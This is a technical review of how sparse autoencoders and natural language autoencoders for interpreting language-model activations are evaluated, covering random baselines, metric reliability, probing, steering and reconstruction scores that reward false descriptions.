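They point out that probing and RAVEL change little as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, even though variance explained falls. But compared with the first row, allowing a learned component of at most 0.31 (less than a tenth of each direction's squared length) closes about three-quarters of the RAVEL gap between the frozen and the fully trained SAE, and about 60% of the gap in variance explained. The soft-frozen SAE's good RAVEL score seems to come mostly from the small part of each direction that it learned. Probing shows no such effect, which makes sense because the probing score never uses the decoder.

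Korznikov and colleagues argue against this reading by calculating that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is less than $10^{-315}$, so the soft-frozen SAE almost certainly can't have a latent that points exactly along that feature. This is correct, but a sum of several latents can point much closer to the feature than any one of them. Suppose four latents each have a component of length 0.6 along the same learned direction $\mathbf{u}$ and a component of length 0.8 in unrelated random directions. Their sum has length 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 along $\mathbf{u}$ and about √4 × 0.8 = 1.6 in other directions, which gives it a cosine of 0.83 with $\mathbf{u}$. The constraint permits this, but the experiments don't establish whether the SAEs do it.

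In response to the idea that latents work in groups, they argue that researchers label and steer with individual latents, so a dictionary that works only in groups would defeat the purpose. They also check groups with the five-latent probing test. Across the three layers and both SAE types, the best frozen baseline scored 3% to 8% below the trained SAE. This range again covers only the best baseline. In the BatchTopK table above, the gap is 0.05 for the frozen decoder and 0.13 for the soft-frozen one, and both gaps are larger than with a single latent.

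Statistical tests tell a similar story. Korznikov and colleagues compared each trained SAE with five frozen versions on three layers and for two SAE types, which makes 30 comparisons per score. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on probing with one latent and in 20 on RAVEL. With three runs per SAE, the remaining cases don't demonstrate equality. For example, the BatchTopK SAE's probing score varied so much between runs that a gap to the frozen decoder of less than about 0.04 could not have been significant, and the measured gap was 0.03. Even scoring one fixed SAE twice can give a difference of that size, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

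Variance explained, the score this kind of work usually criticises, separated learned from random parts more reliably than the alternatives did. Freezing the decoder raised the unexplained variance from 15% to 43% but lowered the one-latent probing score by only 0.03. However, the soft-frozen SAEs explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, so a score of 79% alone doesn't show whether a dictionary learned freely or had to stay close to random directions.

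The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, but a narrower claim about relying on a single score holds. An interpretability score of 0.88 or a RAVEL score of 0.73 isn't enough to establish that a latent's direction is right, because latents whose directions remain mostly random can score equally well. Korznikov and colleagues' protocol fits this narrower claim. They ask people who propose a new kind of SAE to train all three baselines on the same data, evaluate them on every score used as evidence, repeat the runs where possible, and read the gap on each score separately instead of declaring a pass or a fail.

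### Why random directions do so well

Most of the frozen decoder's reconstruction score comes from the size of the dictionary. Suppose we subtract the mean from a 2,304-dimensional activation, scale it to length one, and compare it with 73,728 directions drawn uniformly at random. A typical direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with the activation, positive or negative. The 160 directions with the highest cosines average about 0.066. Each of these, on its own, accounts for less than 1% of the activation's squared length.

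Now add the 160 directions together, each multiplied by its cosine:

- Along the activation, every direction contributes its cosine squared. These contributions all have the same sign, and they add up to 0.69.
- The other parts of the directions are unrelated to one another, so they mostly don't reinforce each other. Their squared lengths add up to about 0.69.

The squared cosine between this sum and the activation is therefore

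$$\frac{0.69^2}{0.69^2 + 0.69} \approx 0.41$$

With the right overall scale, the sum explains 41% of the activation's squared length. This calculation uses nothing specific to language or Gemma, so pure noise of the same dimension would give the same result. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE with uniformly random decoder directions explained 43% of the variance. Drawing the directions from the covariance of real activations raised the score to 57%, and learning them raised it to 85%. Any dictionary of this size at this L0 can therefore get about half of the trained SAE's score.

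Probing benefits from the size of the dictionary in another way, since it picks the best latent for each concept out of tens of thousands. A frozen random encoder can also produce readable latents. At an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on about one token in 460. The tokens that align best with a random vector will often be similar, such as instances of the same word, and a language model can describe what they have in common.

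Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may work in much the same way, with the encoder learning to choose from directions that are still nearly random. In one JumpReLU run, variance explained reached 80% after only 5% of training, when most decoder directions had barely moved, and ended at 86%. This agrees with Liu's finding that reconstruction settles long before the dictionary does. But the measurements of decoder directions cover only the first tenth of training, and the directions may move much further afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues say they haven't confirmed the mechanism.

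The idea is older than SAEs for language models. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) asked why sparse coding worked so well for recognising images. Sparse coding learns a dictionary, then encodes each input with a few of its entries. Coates and Ng separated the two steps so they could combine any dictionary with any encoder, and measured how well a linear classifier recognised images from the resulting codes.

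Each dictionary had 1,600 entries for small colour patches of 108 numbers each. One dictionary was pure noise, one held randomly chosen patches from the images, and others were learned by various methods. The table shows classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Dictionary | Encoder uses only the best entry | Encoder solves for a sparse code | Encoder applies a fixed threshold |
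|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.8% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random patches | 70.1% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 70.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Replacing random patches with a learned dictionary improved accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points. Switching from the first encoder to the second improved it by 6.5 to 8.2 points. On NORB, another image dataset, random patches did better than the learned dictionary (95.0% against 94.1%) when both used the sparse coding encoder.

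Coates and Ng explain that the entries of a large dictionary only need to roughly cover the space the data occupy. A few entries will then be close to any input, and their large coefficients show where the input lies. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, which have no entries to spare.

Two details limit how far this result applies to SAEs. Coates and Ng measured classification, which is closer to probing than to reconstruction, and the frozen decoder also came closest to the trained SAE on probing. And the random dictionary that worked so well was made of real data. Noise was several points worse on CIFAR-10, and on a third dataset it scored 67%, compared with 73% for random samples. The closest equivalent for an SAE would be a frozen decoder filled with randomly chosen activations, centred and scaled to length one. That would be a harder baseline to beat than uniform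 random directions, and it takes no more compute to train.

### Where learning the dictionary clearly helps

Benson and colleagues included a frozen decoder when they trained SAEs on satellite embeddings of ten-metre squares of land. The embeddings came from AlphaEarth, with 64 numbers per vector, and Tessera, with 128. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, and the table shows how much variance each method left unexplained with 16 coefficients.

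| Embedding | First 16 principal components | Frozen random decoder | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 30% | 22% | 2.7% |
| Tessera | 48% | 47% | 8.4% |

Learning the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by a factor of eight on AlphaEarth and between five and six on Tessera. The advantage is much clearer than in Gemma, where the trained BatchTopK SAE improved on the frozen decoder by a factor of three. Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Benson and colleagues drew their random directions without using the data's covariance, and the factor in Gemma is nearly four when the random directions are drawn that way. The rest could have several causes, including their much smaller dictionary, since Coates and Ng expected learning to matter most when the dictionary is small.

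The frozen decoder still beat the first 16 principal components on AlphaEarth, because it could use different directions for each square. On Tessera the two were about equal, so the trained SAE's whole advantage over PCA there came from learning the dictionary.

The geometric calculation also predicts that a random dictionary will do worse on Tessera. For 16 of 1,024 random directions, it gives roughly 60% of variance explained in 64 dimensions and 45% in 128. The measured values were higher, at 78% and 54%, presumably because the encoder had learned something about which combinations work for these data.

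Benson and colleagues' interpretability scores came out very differently. They grouped the classes of existing land maps into 20 concepts, such as water and cropland, and counted how many concepts each latent could detect. A typical raw coordinate of AlphaEarth detected 12 of the 20, which suggests that it mixes many things together. In a trained Matryoshka SAE, 88% of the latents detected at most one. The figure was 89% with a frozen random decoder, so the trained SAE's score alone is not strong evidence of specific latents.

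The reason is simple arithmetic. To count as detecting a concept, a latent had to reach 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For a latent that is either on or off, this score is

$$0.5 + \tfrac12\,(p_{in} - p_{out})$$

where $p_{in}$ is the share of the concept's squares on which the latent fires and $p_{out}$ is the share elsewhere. Reaching 0.65 requires a difference of 30 percentage points. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the average latent fires on only 1.6% of squares, so most latents can't detect any concept by this standard. In fact, 80% of the trained SAE's latents detected none at all. The count rewards a latent for firing rarely, whether or not it has learned anything.

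Latents also varied over much shorter distances than raw coordinates did, with a typical scale of 20 to 33 kilometres compared with 1,240. With the frozen decoder, the scale was 23 kilometres. Benson and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone produces both properties, and that accurate reconstruction comes from learning the dictionary. Two further measures of how well latents match single concepts slightly favoured the trained SAEs. On one, the trained SAE had a matching latent for 140 map classes and the frozen one for 129, from a single run each.

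They also used the baseline to check a practical application. A model that predicts tree height outside its training regions tends to make larger errors at places unlike those it was trained on. Measuring this difference with SAE codes ranked the errors better than measuring it with the raw vectors. On AlphaEarth, however, an untrained random code of the same size and sparsity helped just as much, and on Tessera it gave about a third of the gain. Without this control, the improvement would have looked like evidence that the SAE had found useful concepts.

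### Randomise the model instead

A frozen baseline shows what the SAE gains by learning, but not whether its latents reflect anything the language model learned, because a trained SAE may be picking up patterns already in the text. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs as usual on a language model with randomised weights.

They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on the residual stream of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in several versions:

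- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of each token with fresh noise every time it occurred.

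A word still has the same input vector each time it appears in the randomised models but not in the control, so nothing in the control's activations can reliably identify the word.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in passages fitted those descriptions. The scores for trained and randomised models were similar, and both were far above the control. The randomised models were also much closer to the trained one than to the control in variance explained and in the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues changed the dictionary size and L0, and when they trained some SAEs on ten times as much text.

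The interpretability score was also insensitive to SAE quality. Very small SAEs trained on Pythia-1B, with only two latents per dimension and an L0 of 4, had clearly lower variance explained and loss recovered. Their interpretability scores were still close to those of the ordinary SAEs.

Loss recovered can't be used to compare a trained model with a random one. A random model predicts text very badly whether it receives the original activations, the reconstructions or zeros. Zero ablation therefore barely changes its loss, and because that change is the denominator of the score, the ratio is meaningless.

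One measure did separate the models. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and added up its activation on each vocabulary item. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on item $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on the word "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1 nats. For trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. For randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. For the control, it was high throughout.

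A latent can score well without being interesting. In the paper's examples from an untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". These latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions predict their firing well, but the model had not learned anything. The SAEs for this model also had about five latents for every vocabulary item, which left plenty of room for common words to have their own.

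The control also has high-entropy latents, but they fire on many unrelated tokens and their descriptions are poor, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against the interpretability score for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the randomised models, latents that fired on more kinds of token were harder to describe. Only the trained model also had latents with both high entropy and good descriptions. An average over all latents hides this group, and could even make a trained model look worse if abstract latents are harder to describe than latents for single words.

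The SAEs haven't necessarily made a mistake on the randomised models. The activations really do contain the identity of the current token, and a latent that detects "papers" is a correct description of part of them. Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network leaves such structure intact. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. After multiplication by any weight matrix it becomes

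$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

This is the same sparse code with new directions, so an SAE can still find it. Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. To reconstruct the outputs of a small random network, SAEs needed only slightly denser codes when the input was plain Gaussian noise than when it had real sparse structure. The paper leaves open which explanation accounts for the results on Pythia.

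The paper's conclusion changed between versions. The first, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the problem to the metrics and limits the finding to "many settings" and to high average scores taken alone. The revised claim fits the evidence better, because the entropy results show that SAEs on trained models find something that SAEs on random models don't.

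A model with the original embeddings and matched random weights is a sensible control for the claim that latents show what a model has learned. It removes everything training produced except the embeddings and the scale of the weights. Comparing individual latents is more informative than comparing averages. If a latent for legal language has close counterparts in the random model that fire on "court" and "plaintiff", its description may be accurate, but the latent is weak evidence that the trained model has a concept of law.

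## Choose other scores to set beside reconstruction

Most people evaluating an SAE start with SAEBench, a suite of eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues, who assembled it, call the curve of reconstruction against L0 necessary but not sufficient for judging SAEs, because small gains on it don't necessarily bring better latents or better results on practical tasks.

### Whether better reconstruction carries over

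The evidence comes from more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, all trained on the same data in the same order. On Gemma-2-2B with L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best and Matryoshka came fifth. But with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, and two tests called SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs were worst at reconstruction, but the largest ones did best at probing with one latent when L0 was above 200.

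Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every kind of SAE. It also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Someone who kept widening a dictionary and tracked only loss recovered would see the score improve and miss that more latents were developing gaps, like the "animal" latent that doesn't fire on dogs.

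No single L0 was best on every measure. A low L0 often improved interpretability, while a high one improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and recommend comparing methods at several values. They also advise against combining the measures into one number, since the weights would be arbitrary.

Matryoshka's five wins look less secure now than they did in 2025, because a later audit found that SCR and TPP are unreliable.

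### How far to trust each score

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited six SAE scores, including these two:

- **SCR** (spurious correlation removal) trains a classifier for profession on biased data, such as text in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero.
- **TPP** (targeted probe perturbation) trains one classifier per profession, sets the latents that matter most to one of them to zero, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

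The audit also covered sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that replaces the original five datasets with the 113 used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025).

Chanin first scored one SAE from Gemma Scope five times with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any variation was noise in the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, a gap between two SAEs that have each been scored once is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

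$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
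| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |

With 50 latents removed, a difference in TPP must be almost as large as the score itself to be meaningful. RAVEL's combined score is steady across runs because the variations in its two halves nearly cancel in the average. Runs that change the intended fact more successfully also disturb the other facts more.

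These thresholds are a rough guide for other SAEs, since the noise differed by up to a factor of about two across the four Chanin tested. They also leave out variation from retraining the same SAE.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the planted features of SynthSAEBench and compared their ranking on each score with their ranking on how well they recovered those features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

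| Score | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one planted feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR tends to give better dictionaries lower scores. With 10 removed, it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the planted features themselves, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though its result in the table looks acceptable. On three variants of the planted data, SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each variant had only five trained SAEs. TPP at its usual setting of 10 had no relation to recovery.

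Sparse probing did better, but it didn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Planted features can't be used to test automated interpretability or RAVEL, because they have no meaning in words.

### MSE is precise about the wrong quantity

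Chanin's third test tracked scores during the training of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with L0 values of 50 or 100. For each score, Chanin divided the spread between SAEs by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next.

| Score | Spread between SAEs ÷ jitter |
|---|---|
| MSE and variance explained | 14.2 |
| KL divergence after splicing | 10.4 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
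| RAVEL, combined score | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

No other score separated the SAEs as cleanly as MSE. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when it removed only 10. Anyone relying on those scores would have concluded that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends dropping both scores.

The comparison somewhat overstates how useful MSE is, because an SAE with 100 active latents will normally reconstruct better than one with 50, and we could predict that from L0 alone. In a harder test, Chanin fixed L0 at 100 and trained four Matryoshka SAE variants from three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested groups of latents they sampled at each training step. MSE ranked them in the same order for every seed. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between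 the variants from noise: MSE, variance explained, cosine similarity, the share of latents in use, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. Nine scores ranked a different variant first for each seed, including SCR with 10 latents and ordinary sparse probing with one.

The variant with the fewest nested groups always had the lowest MSE, unsurprisingly, since training on extra groups means the SAE is no longer optimized only to reconstruct well with all its latents. But the variant with one more group than that always scored best on sae-probes with five latents. MSE shows clearly which SAE reconstructs best, but a different SAE can do best on a noisier score that is closer to what we want to know.

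Even useful scores can stay high when a dictionary is broken. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and automated interpretability at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An evaluation that used only probing and written descriptions would therefore pass an SAE whose directions are all wrong. Of the scores in the audit, sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score are the best additions to reconstruction, because sae-probes tests when latents fire and RAVEL also tests what they do to the model. Measuring small differences between SAEs with either score requires several training runs.

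### How automated interpretability can mislead

Automated interpretability is harder to replace, because it is the only one of these scores that concerns whether anyone can describe a latent. The first thing to check is its floor, the score a judge can get without using the description. In SAEBench, the judge sees 14 passages for each latent, four that were chosen because they activate it and ten chosen at random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. Chanin's SAE with random weights scored 69%, and the trained one 79%. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and other passages, which puts the floor at 50%, so their 0.90 isn't comparable with SAEBench scores.

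The random passages also make the test lenient towards broad descriptions. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of insulin, which occur in one passage in 1,000, and its description is "medical text", which fits 5% of passages. The judge gets all four activating passages right and wrongly flags an average of 0.5 of the ten random ones. The score is 13.5/14, or 96%, although only one in 50 passages that fit the description activates the latent. An overly narrow description, such as "insulin doses for children", might miss two of the four activating passages and score 12/14, or 86%.

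The test therefore rewards recall (catching the passages that activate the latent) much more than precision (leaving out those that don't). Replacing the ten random passages with medical ones that don't mention insulin would fix this, because the judge would then flag all 14 passages and the broad description would score 29%.

Very dense latents are trivially easy to predict, as Gao and colleagues found, at least if the test counts random passages that activate them as positives. If 100 of 65,000 latents are dense, a uniform sample of 1,000 would include only one or two of them, so they would barely affect the average score. Weighting by firing frequency, as Smith and colleagues recommend, gives dense latents more influence on the average but can also reward their trivial descriptions. It is safer to report dense latents separately and read their descriptions.

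Some automatic descriptions of latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" that picked out Italian concepts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, shows how much such errors can matter. Wu and colleagues took 500 descriptions of latents for each of four layers in the Gemma 2 models and had a language model write passages that did or didn't contain each concept. Some passages without the concept used a related word in another sense, which makes broad descriptions easier to catch. Latents chosen by their descriptions detected the concepts with an average AUC of only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues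 instead used labelled examples to choose the best latent from the same SAE, the average rose to 0.917. The SAE usually contained a good detector for the concept, but it was often not the latent with the matching description.

Even 0.917 is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and difference in means, the simplest method based on activations, scored 0.942. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, and uses the result as a direction.

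### Probing against simple classifiers

The scores so far mostly compare SAEs with one another. A practical test also has to include whatever someone without an SAE would use.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes worked like ordinary sparse probing, but with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes available and once without, then compared the two choices on test data. This avoids giving SAEs credit for a lucky test result.

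With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC was only 0.64 after translation into French because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

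An earlier result from Anthropic had slightly favoured SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues worked out how that could happen:

| Comparison | Tasks won by SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Both methods see only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes use every token, rivals only the last | 19.6% |
| Both can use every token | 8.7% |

Well over half of the apparent gain came from letting the SAE see more of the text than its rivals could.

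An SAE latent that fires on ungrammatical text led researchers to wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and so did logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences. The latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones, which seemed to favour SAEs, but it must therefore have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority.

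One objection in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a discussion on LessWrong, was that using the same layer for every task is unfair to SAEs. A concept might correspond to a few latents at one layer and be spread over many at another, which would hurt a sparse probe more than a probe that can use the whole activation. Another point was that these results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features. That is right, because a probe needs labelled examples of something we already know to look for. The comparison bears directly on claims that an SAE is a better monitor or classifier, and those claims need to be tested against a well-tuned probe.

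### Steering against prompting

The other half of *AxBench* tests steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a concept into its answers. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. On average, SAEs scored 0.165, difference in means scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

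Wu and colleagues blamed bad automatic descriptions for part of the SAEs' poor result. But choosing latents that detected the concept better slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some latents mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both strongly. When they amplified a latent that fired on "primary", the model repeated "school". Another latent steered the model towards fluent text about hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most were among the hair-related tokens it promoted. A description based on the passages that activate a latent can therefore be accurate but still be a poor guide to steering.

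One proposal is to turn up each latent once on a neutral prompt and discard those that barely raise the probability of the words their directions point to. The table gives steering scores for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
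| SAE, as scored by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as scored by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as scored by Arad and colleagues, after filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their unfiltered scores were already well above those of Wu and colleagues. In their own set-up, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the rival methods were scored on all 500. In a sample from all layers, a threshold ten times looser than the one used for the last row still removed about 60% of latents. The result shows that some latents steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may find that its latent was removed.

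A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), changed the descriptions. It matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums these latents steered about as well as LoRA, but overall they steered less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each latent. They say that *AxBench* used a single strength for all latents, but the *AxBench* paper describes choosing one for each concept, so better labels are a more convincing explanation for the better results. However, steering is easier when concepts are chosen because they match a latent well than when they are fixed in advance.

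Later work in 2026 also suggests that the difficulty is in selecting latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that failed to respond at any strength tested ranged from 2.7% at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at another. A steering score should therefore be reported with the layer, the rule for choosing latents and the number discarded.

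A steering test can still be useful when steering loses to a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is hard to beat, since developers train models to follow instructions, and they call steering a form of controlled damage. But they value it as a check on labels. If turning up a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label, which passages alone can't provide.

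## Check explanations that are written in words

An SAE's latents get written labels only after training. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no latents and uses the written description itself as the code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes the method. An NLA has no L0 or decoder directions, so many of the earlier checks don't apply. It still gets a reconstruction score, which can be high even when nearly every claim in the description is false.

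### How the method works

An NLA consists of two language models, both built from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training has four steps:

1. Collect activations from one middle-to-late layer and scale each to length one.
2. Ask a separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read the text leading up to each activation and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude sees only the text, never the activation.
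3. Fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this supervised start, the variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4.
4. Switch to reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training makes the descriptions with the lowest squared error more likely, and also trains the reconstructor to reduce that error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in step 3.

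The paper's NLAs for three Claude models ended up explaining 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. The formula correctly subtracts the mean, but because of the scaling in step 1, the scores aren't comparable with those of SAEs measured in the original units.

Reconstruction error can be low even when the text is false. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "dog" for activations about cats and "cat" for activations about dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the score would be as good as with the right words.

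Text can score well on reconstruction without being readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some early runs without the supervised start began producing garbled text while the variance explained rose. Garbled text can carry more information than fluent English. A text of 150 tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 2,600 bits, compared with 450 bits for fluent English of the same length, assuming 3 bits per token.

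### Starting from false descriptions

The supervised start keeps the text readable, but it also means the descriptions begin as another model's guesses. To test how much those guesses matter, a group of researchers used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions Claude followed in step 2.

They first added irrelevant material to the starting descriptions. When every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, only 0.6% still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Training removed these additions because they took up space without helping the reconstruction.

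The researchers then told Claude to make every statement false. For a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and score each from 0 to 1 for whether it was true of the passage. They call a claim that fits the passage "plausible" rather than "true" because it may not describe what the model computed.

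| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's own descriptions, after step 3 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained by the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start nearly caught up with the normal NLA on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction while the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds.

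The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's configuration used 100,000 and reached 0.75. The experiment's NLAs were also much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for which the researchers report plausibility rates of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Yet the Opus NLA explained less of the variance (0.61) than either of the experiment's NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the fall from 21% to 7.6% may not occur in larger models. But one NLA that scores 0.68 when almost all its claims are false is enough to show that a high score doesn't imply true descriptions.

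### What the reconstructor uses

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details are enough for reconstruction. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, like the swapped cats and dogs, and the reconstructor learns the pattern.

The first explanation has more support. Descriptions from the released NLAs for open models usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. When the researchers kept only this last paragraph of Claude's starting descriptions, the NLA still reached 0.67, with less training than the normal one. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a post about Anthropic's NLA for Gemma 3 12B, likewise reports that deleting the last paragraph of finished descriptions increased the reconstruction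 error much more than deleting the first two together.

Much of the remaining text may be padding. In another experiment, on Qwen3-8B, a small penalty on length made descriptions 28% shorter without reducing the variance explained. A larger penalty shortened them by about 40% and reduced the variance explained by only 0.015.

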